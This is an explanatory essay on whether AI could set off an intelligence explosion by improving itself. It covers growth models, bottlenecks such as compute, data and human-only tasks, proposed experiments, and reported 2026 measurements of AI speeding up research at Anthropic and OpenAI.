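The two columns are identical for the first three years and nine months. After that, the second has no asymptote because of the minimum, but it still grows exponentially, increasing sixteenfold every year.

Ord turns this into a theorem about generation time, the time that one round of the improvement loop takes. Under the theorem, A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds can happen before that date, and the gains in A must sum to infinity. Generation times of 1, ½, ¼ and so on satisfy the first condition, while 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on don't, even though they also shrink towards zero. If generation time has any positive minimum, an asymptote is impossible,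 however large the gain from each round.

He illustrates the theorem with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a unit of time, say a year, and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after about two years it has 620 digits, yet the process has no asymptote. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. After four rounds A is still about 3.1, but this process has an asymptote roughly a hundred years away. The first process would alarm most people far more, so whether an explosion has an asymptote is a bad guide to how dangerous it is.

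Li and colleagues find a similar result when they add a delay to Chan and colleagues' equation, so that an improvement increases the AI workforce only after developers have put it into use. Any fixed delay removes the asymptote, even if r is very high. With a three-month delay and the original values of λ and β, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Growth is still double exponential, and it is faster than in the right-hand column above because each round brings a bigger percentage gain than the last, instead of always doubling A.

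Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and a fixed delay would rule that out. Chan and colleagues' looser definition requires AI to speed up progress dramatically, so that years of advances fit into months, but the speed-up doesn't have to keep growing. As Ord notes, if AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed there, every year would bring a decade of progress.

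The length of a round depends on what the loop improves. An agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving the way developers train a new model takes months, and designing the next generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly because they change only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold without changing the underlying model is unlikely to get very far. Developers can shorten the slower loops a good deal, but each will probably still take some minimum time.

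### The phases of an explosion

Ord therefore expects the growth curve to change shape over time. Before an explosion begins, human researchers improve AI at a roughly exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speed and growth is faster than exponential. Once generation times stop falling, growth is exponential again but much quicker than before, provided each generation still improves on the last by about the same percentage. Eventually AI approaches a ceiling and the curve levels off.

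The equations with an asymptote could fit the period of falling generation times well, but they could not predict where the process ends, because that depends on the ceiling.

Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead. An intelligence explosion might also stop long before AI reasoned perfectly. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than another kind of program on the same chip. Training data may leave out what people know but can't put into words. More intelligence may also require more energy and materials than one solar system can supply, and collecting them from other stars would be slow. The first AI in the series might have a flaw that its successors inherit. Explosions could therefore end at very different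 levels of intelligence, and wouldn't necessarily produce an all-knowing AI.

During an explosion, the next phase would be hard to predict. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, someone using the equation with a constant p would conclude that an asymptote was coming. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and this curve has no asymptote. Ord points out that no measurement over a limited period can settle the question, because later growth can make up for a slow stage, and fast growth can run into a limit.

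Even telling acceleration from steady growth takes time. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement arrive and knows both the initial pace and how much progress would speed up if it were accelerating. If each improvement makes software 1% better, their formula implies that the observer must see well over a hundred improvements to tell the two apart with 95% reliability, and more than half of the expected time to the asymptote still remains. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the observer needs only eight or nine, but by then about nine-tenths of the time has passed. Real observers know much less, and AI companies tend to release improvements in large steps.

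### What would have to reach infinity

These equations treat A as a single number, but nobody is sure what it should measure. Ord notes that efficiency isn't intelligence, so the model with λ and β describes an explosion in the supply of AI labour. A million copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would have. The model could underestimate growth because it leaves out gains in intelligence, and AI would presumably also work on making itself more intelligent.

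Chan and colleagues discuss two kinds of efficiency. If A measures how cheaply a company can run a given AI system, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, as the derivation of p requires. If A measures how cheaply the company can train a system, doubling A gives it a better system but no more copies. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the better system does the work of twice as many researchers, which they call potentially questionable. The existing estimates of r use training efficiency, so the worked example depends on that assumption.

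The choice of scale matters less for an asymptote than for acceleration. Chalmers had worried that taking the logarithm of a measure could make an explosion disappear. Doing so can turn exponential or even faster growth into much slower growth, but if A goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that the date stays the same under any change of scale that leaves the new measure without an upper limit.

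The problem arises with measures that have a limit. Suppose an AI system gets 99% of its tasks right, so it fails once in every hundred. At 99.9% it fails once in a thousand. If it improved until it never failed, the average number of tasks between failures would be infinite, but its accuracy would have risen by only one percentage point. Physicists had the same problem with Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which had an infinity at the event horizon. They took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates.

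The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ord warns that this popular measure of AI progress is rather like the number of tasks between failures. A model with an infinite time horizon could reliably do tasks of the kinds METR tests, however long they were. But it might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity, and another system might be able to solve much harder problems with less computing.

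Efficiency can be misleading in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it could keep accelerating while capabilities did not, for example if there were a hard ceiling on what a model could do. If developers judged their progress only by how few resources they needed to match GPT-2, infinite efficiency would mean only that they could reproduce a 2019 language model using no resources.

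## What could slow self-improvement

The example from Chan and colleagues, in which AI progress becomes ten times faster within 17 months, leaves out most of the possible obstacles. It assumes that AI can do every part of the research, that experiments never have to wait for computers or data, and that a better model exists as soon as someone knows how to build it. The result also depends heavily on r, the returns to research effort, which nobody has measured well. People who have studied these obstacles disagree about how much they matter. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), argue that automating AI research probably wouldn't be enough to speed up AI progress.

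### Ideas that get harder to find

Most fields of research get harder as they go on. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more research to keep improving at the same rate. Chipmakers, for instance, needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep up Moore's law.

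Progress can still accelerate if r is above 1, which only requires each doubling of software efficiency to take less than twice as much research as the one before. Computer hardware easily met this condition, even though new ideas for improving it were getting harder to find. The research organisation Forethought cites estimates that the cost of computing halved five to seven times for each doubling of total research spending, though it thinks these may be too high. The estimates also include spending on equipment as well as people. Automation with a fixed stock of computers would add only labour, so the relevant r is lower.

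*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compares how fast AI software improved with how fast research effort grew. Its measure, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. The central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models have the highest estimate, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields reach down to 0.73 and 0.38, so they include both an explosion (r above 1) and a fizzle (r below 1).

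Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from a similar estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. It raises this to between 1 and 4, because the data leave out new capabilities and improvements that developers make after the main training run. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where computing power stops growing. Both adjustments are based mostly on judgement.

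The measure of research effort is a weak point in estimates of r. Nobody knows how many people have worked on language models, so Ho and Whitfill used publications in the field as a stand-in. They describe this as a count of papers, while Chan and colleagues describe it as a count of unique authors. Either count leaves out contributions from outside the field. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which owe a lot to computer vision. But counting everyone in computer vision would include many people who contributed nothing to language models. The omission distorts r only if the number of missing researchers grew at a different rate. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than the AI companies, so an estimate based on the companies alone would be too low. Using OpenAI's staff and computing power, they estimate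 r at just under 1.

The rate of software progress is just as uncertain. The usual assumption is that training a model to a given level takes a third as much compute as it did the year before. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a tenth as a better guess, with a plausible range from a half to a fiftieth. Since r is roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, tenfold yearly progress instead of threefold would about double r.

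Growing compute may bias the historical figures for r in the opposite direction, making them too high for a company with a fixed number of chips. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a scale of 10^15 computing operations, and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that scale. A company that switched to transformers once and then bought more chips every year would therefore appear to make steady progress in software from a single new idea. Most of the long-run gain in these experiments came from this switch and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, whose benefit also grows with scale. Progress of this kind would stop if compute stopped growing.

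The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the largest estimates of the effect come from extending the curve to runs a hundred thousand times bigger. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found ideas that work best at large scale because their employers kept scaling up. With a fixed number of chips, researchers would look for different ideas, as academic labs already do to some extent.

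Progress could be fast at first even if r is below 1. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and automation initially cuts the doubling time of software to one month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. After these five doublings, which take about ten months in total, software would be about 30 times better.

However high r is now, it must eventually fall, because software can't improve forever on the same hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes there is room for 6 to 16 tenfold improvements after AI can do all of the research. This range is little more than a guess, but even the low end, a millionfold gain, is more than the 130,000-fold gain needed to make progress ten times faster in the previous section's slowest accelerating case. However, r could drop below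 1 long before software reached its limit.

### Computers for experiments

A company with a million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of OpenAI's spending on research, and people for the rest. Under a standard economic formula, a company with fixed compute would then need eight times as many researchers to double its research effort. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r would fall by two-thirds, and even 1.9 would become about 0.6. If Epoch AI is right about tenfold yearly progress, that 0.6 would rise to about 1.3.

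That formula assumes a particular trade-off between researchers and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the trade-off from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their costs, as we would expect if companies can easily use one in place of the other. The paper's first estimate of the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, meaning that when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, companies use about 2.6% more of it per researcher. An elasticity above 1 means that plentiful researchers can largely make up for scarce compute.

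Their second estimate uses the same companies but gives the opposite answer. It counts experiments near the size of a company's largest models instead of raw compute. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages, although computing operations got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as people do with something they can't replace. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so hiring more researchers without running more experiments would achieve nothing.

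Neither estimate is strong evidence. The data include only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024, that research always used a third as much compute as training the finished models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

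The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they don't, better software alone relieves the shortage. Once researchers can train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop can run experiments of that kind. But if an experiment is useful only when it is close to the frontier, better software improves the experiment and the frontier model by the same factor, so the number of useful experiments never rises while hardware is fixed.

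OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute, which suggests that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. But small runs greatly understated the transformer's advantage, so researchers shouldn't rely on them too much. Whitfill and Wu point out that if a company can learn from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many, but this is a one-time gain. To escape the compute bottleneck permanently, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones.

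Forethought suggests that abundant AI labour could also reduce wasted compute by finding bugs before an experiment starts, choosing experiments more carefully, and watching each one and stopping it as soon as the answer is clear. More of the work could move to the tools and instructions around a model, which take less compute to test.

A real bottleneck may still allow a large speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works out a case in which compute is fixed and the elasticity is about 0.83, a little below the threshold of 1. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, or a year's progress in 12 days. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same formula gives at most a doubling of the pace. An elasticity below 1 therefore does not by itself rule out years of progress in months.

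### Data and feedback

Training data may also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present pace of progress past 2028. Experts can write out solutions for a model to learn from, but this gets harder once the model is better than the experts.

In code and mathematics, models can keep improving without human examples to follow. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which ones succeed, and the model learns from the result. Much of AI research works in a similar way, since an agent can change a training program and quickly see whether a small model learns faster. In biology, AI may propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but people still have to test them in cells and patients, which is slow and expensive and gives noisy results. Judgement is also hard to train, because no program can quickly show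 whether a research strategy or a new law was wise.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that progress is more likely to accelerate in easily checked work than in every kind of work, at least in the near term. AI might solve old problems in mathematics one after another while improving only slowly at messier jobs. The gap could also close suddenly if a system that was good only at improving AI programs discovered a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with the messy jobs too.

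Better data may also explain much of the progress that researchers have credited to better algorithms. Epoch AI points to the billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data, and to how much a model can gain by learning from another model's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If progress depends on buying human expertise, automated researchers can't speed it up much. But AI can filter data, write new problems and build practice tasks that score themselves. DistilBERT shows that a model can approach its teacher with little compute, but surpassing the teacher is a different problem.

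### The tasks that stay human

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster. That work now takes 0.9 days, but the other ten days are unchanged. The whole project therefore takes 10.9 days, which is only about nine times faster.

| Share of the work that AI does 100 times faster | Days for the whole project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
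| None | 100 | none |
| 50% | 50.5 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10.9 | 9 times |
| 99% | 2.0 | 50 times |
| 100% | 1 | 100 times |

Making the AI even faster would hardly help, because the project would take ten days even if the AI did its 90% instantly. Automating more of the work helps a great deal, and automating the last tenth adds far more speed than automating the first nine-tenths. AI could therefore do most of a company's research for some time with only a moderate effect on progress, and the effect could then grow very quickly as the remaining human tasks were automated.

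Researchers can sometimes replace human work with extra machine work. Instead of asking an expert to choose the best two of twenty ideas to test, a company could have its agents test all twenty. But this takes ten times as many experiments, so a company that relies less on experts may run short of compute.

Many researchers also expect choosing ideas to be the hardest part of research to automate. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two thought that AI could produce plenty of ideas, but that it would be difficult to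 tell which were good. One PhD student said it's hard to train a model to recognise a field-changing idea in advance because nobody can do so reliably.

Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI predicts better than human experts which research ideas will work. This is encouraging evidence for automating ordinary choices between experiments, though it may not apply to rare, field-changing ideas. They also cite a theoretical result by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, who found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion despite tasks that are hard to automate. Nobody yet has good data on which tasks those will be.

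### Growth spurts

AI may also speed up progress for a while and then run out of things it can improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose training a model requires two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one of them. When AI makes that process ten times cheaper, the total cost falls to 55% of the original, so the same budget buys 1.8 times as much training. Making the process 100 times cheaper raises this to 1.98 times. It can never exceed 2, because the other process still costs as much as before.

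Some improvements also have a low ceiling. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, it can be made at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when it makes a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of new models, where a proper test takes many. Someone who measured progress early in a spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

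METR tested how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors estimated that each 1% improvement took about $2,500 worth of work. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, and a better model might find what they missed. Still, they show why an early burst of cheap discoveries is poor evidence that the discoveries will continue.

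### Waiting for training runs

Some steps take time no matter how many researchers there are. A large training run takes three months or more, so the waiting adds up if each generation of AI can build only a slightly better one. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard equation for research in general implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately, but even they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries can't begin until others are complete.

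Developers can improve a finished model between large training runs, and they can also make the runs shorter. Forethought gives the example of a company with a two-month run and a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency. The company could use the whole gain to train a more capable model, or it could finish in a third of the time, about 20 days, and still have a tenfold gain left for capability. If it did the same in every generation, the runs would keep getting shorter.

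The length of a training run is partly a business decision. When progress is slow, a company can wait months for a somewhat better model. When progress is fast, the model may be out of date before it is finished, so shorter runs make more sense. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion instead of preventing it. That seems reasonable, since a minimum length for each round removes the vertical asymptote but still allows very fast growth. Chan and colleagues caution that there is no direct evidence on how much long runs slow progress, or on how far developers can shorten them.

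### Experiments that could settle the disputes

Better estimates of r require figures that AI companies mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their training efficiency improves and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. Researchers could also retrain old and new designs at several sizes, including much larger ones than in the LSTM comparison, to find out how much of the past improvement depended on growing compute.

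To measure the compute bottleneck, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to save money. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone helped almost as much as doubling both, compute would not be much of a constraint. Researchers could also rank new ideas in small training runs and check whether the ranking holds in large ones.

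Researchers could help settle the dispute about data by training an old model design on new data and a new design on old data, then comparing how much each change improves performance. To find out which research tasks still need people, companies could give real research problems to people, AI agents and mixed teams with equal budgets. If the agents stopped improving early while the mixed teams continued to improve, a record of what the people contributed would show which tasks were holding the agents back. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether those tasks were changing.

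Training time is easier to study, because a company could use the compute it would normally spend on one long run for several short runs in succession, then compare the final models. But only a few companies can afford experiments as large as a frontier training run, and outsiders would depend on them to publish the results.

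## Measurements of AI speeding up its own development

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let researchers from METR, the evaluation organisation that estimates time horizons, study internal data of a kind that AI companies normally keep private. The researchers published their findings on 5 November. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though the companies it evaluates give it access to their models.

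### Two years of progress in one

METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and efficiency, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. The blogger thezvi quotes their findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. No single benchmark is useful for long, because models soon pass nearly all of it, but an index can put models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this scale 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The size of a point is arbitrary, so another index could give a different ratio.

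Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. thezvi admits that, based on the public models alone, someone could still argue that progress jumped once, with the model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

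METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval because the index may be misleading. The index mostly covers work that a computer can check, and Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent growth look faster by comparison. But METR notes that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Its staff had thought beforehand that a clear acceleration would be surprising, and they still disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

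METR had the compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most mundane explanation, did not cause the faster pace. Steady growth in Anthropic's compute would not explain it, since that growth would already be part of the old pace.

METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI, though Infobae reports that METR considers this number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and the effects of the different causes add together, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. One may be the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four public measures of progress had sped up, and that a separate trend for reasoning models, two to three times as steep as the trend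 for other models, fit the data best. METR's comparison period includes the switch to reasoning models, so some of the later speed-up may come from a better kind of model rather than from AI doing research.

People still run the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds them up mainly as an assistant, with some signs that the work it does alone will soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the finding in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

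Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic could not change METR's conclusions, and METR was free to contradict the company. According to KSL, METR said in a separate review published at the same time that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

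### What the companies count

Companies mostly publish figures on how much work AI does, which are easier to collect than figures on the pace of progress. The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its products, and that each engineer produces about eight times as much code as a few years ago. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often agents complete real research tasks without help. The table also includes figures from Chan and colleagues on work at Anthropic that AI did with only high-level supervision.

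| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code added per person per day | 1 (average for 2021–2024) | 8 (spring 2026) |
| Anthropic | Work done with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Success on research tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | Success on research tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
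| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | $1,500 (September 2026) | $2,400 (October 2026) |

AI can't double the pace of progress just by doing 26% of the work. Even if it did that part of the old work instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Most of a doubling would have to come from AI helping people with the rest of their work, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR.

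OpenAI's averages also combine tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run, 35% at launching one, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

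### Twelve times as productive?

Some Anthropic employees give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those who used the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual productivity gains aren't the same as gains for the whole company.

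Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what an earlier claim of fourfold productivity would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would do equally well if it lost all AI assistance but its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking as well as while coding. The author thought this very unlikely. Shortly before the Mythos announcement, *My picture of the present in AI* gave an outside estimate of about 1.6 times for the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic.

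Employees may be answering the easier question of how much AI speeds up the tasks they give it. An agent that makes a chart in five minutes instead of an hour is 12 times as fast. But if the researcher would never have spent an hour on that chart, the agent has saved much less than 55 minutes of useful work.

People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a 2025 trial by METR in which 16 programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

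Those tools are long out of date. By its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR had newer data on how AI speeds up programmers. Returning participants now took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The real gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they would need it for. The older trial is still relevant to the Slack polls, because its participants misjudged their own speed by almost 40 percentage points. In May, METR (2026) cited its earlier research on such misjudgements when it criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report. The survey also had a small sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

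OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the people on their team or, asked separately, 30% of the team's compute. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. Someone who believed in a twelvefold gain should be willing to give up 11 out of 12 colleagues. The choice is still hypothetical, but this is a better question because it makes people think about what they would lose.

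The eightfold rise in code was counted directly, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, agrees that it doesn't mean eight times as much research but thinks it is still informative. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every piece of code still needs as much other work as before. Even if coding became instant, the researcher would only have time for twice as much of the other work, so code output could at most double. So either researchers can use extra code to replace some of the other work, or much of the extra code has little value.

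Kwa takes the first view and concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of a researcher at Anthropic. Under a common economic formula that weights the two halves equally, eight times as much code yields √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If coding had been only a quarter of the work, the formula would give 1.7. His conclusion also depends on a line of code being as good as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with him. A reader who replied to Kwa described the less optimistic possibility, in which a team can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often as it used to.

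A researcher who gets 2.8 times as much done may not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because experiments still have to wait for computers. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with an eightfold rise in code. The twelvefold figure is much harder to believe, unless it refers only to the tasks where AI helps most.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizons cover a longer period than its work at Anthropic and include models from many companies. To measure how long each task takes a person, METR mostly pays skilled professionals to do it and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve relating task length to the agent's chance of success, and the time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

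A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster. An agent with that horizon can't do half of everything that people do in two hours, and the tasks used to measure it come mainly from software, machine learning and computer security. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people who set the times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is two hours of work for a new employee, and an experienced one might need much less.

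In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found a horizon of about 50 minutes for the best models and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours is five doublings, which took about 20 months rather than the almost three years they would have taken at the old rate.

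Individual measurements are very rough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. The model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of the upper limit of its ability. METR warned in May that its old tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The harder tasks address this problem but make the new figures less comparable with the old ones.

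The longer record confirms that progress is faster, but it doesn't show how much of the change AI caused. The doubling time has roughly halved, which seems to match the doubled pace at Anthropic. But the 2025 paper had already suggested that the trend might have sped up in 2024, when AI was doing very little AI research.

AI also does worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test next is a large part of research, so this weakness matters more to self-improvement than to most programming. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.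 Even in programming, passing an automatic check isn't always enough. METR's *Notes* summarise a March study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons badly exaggerate what AI can do at work. OpenAI's figures support him about what agents can do now. Its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, so the task length at which they succeed half the time is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27. Naam also says that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Agents seem to be much less capable at real research than on the tests, but their success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled in seven months.

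### The 15% threshold

A faster pace doesn't show that AI progress can keep accelerating by itself. Using existing data, Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September that the acceleration is self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents came into use was 9% per point. At that rate, research productivity doubles after about eight points, compared with five at 15%.

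The gap between 9% and 15% isn't very large given how uncertain both numbers are. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, which have the problems described above. The 15% depends on the returns to research effort, which researchers can't yet measure well. If those returns were twice as high as Cunningham and colleagues assumed and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their 9% estimate. They also thought the 9% was rising, so they didn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

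METR's assessment makes a higher figure more plausible. METR examined the models that Anthropic's research produced as well as engineers' accounts of their work, and found a larger acceleration than some well-informed people had expected. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and many people shortened their forecasts after the report came out. But outsiders can't convert METR's doubling into a percentage per point, because they would need to know how many points Anthropic's models gained and how much more productive its research became, separately from everything else that affects the pace. Anthropic's index may also use a slightly different scale from Epoch's.

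Even if AI is speeding up progress, it may not be able to do so without more people or computers. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but it didn't show that progress would continue if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The agents themselves need a lot of computing. At list prices, $2,400 a day comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days, and OpenAI's heaviest users spend nearly ten times as much. Some of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI may therefore depend on how quickly companies can buy more computing power to run it.

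METR saw no obstacle that would prevent further progress within the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. It has compared only two periods so far, and a one-time increase in pace would look much like the first year of a self-sustaining acceleration. If Anthropic is still improving its models at about twice the old rate a year from now, a one-time increase will be the better explanation. A pace of three or four times the old rate would be stronger evidence of a feedback loop, especially if the company's staff and computing power had grown no faster than before.

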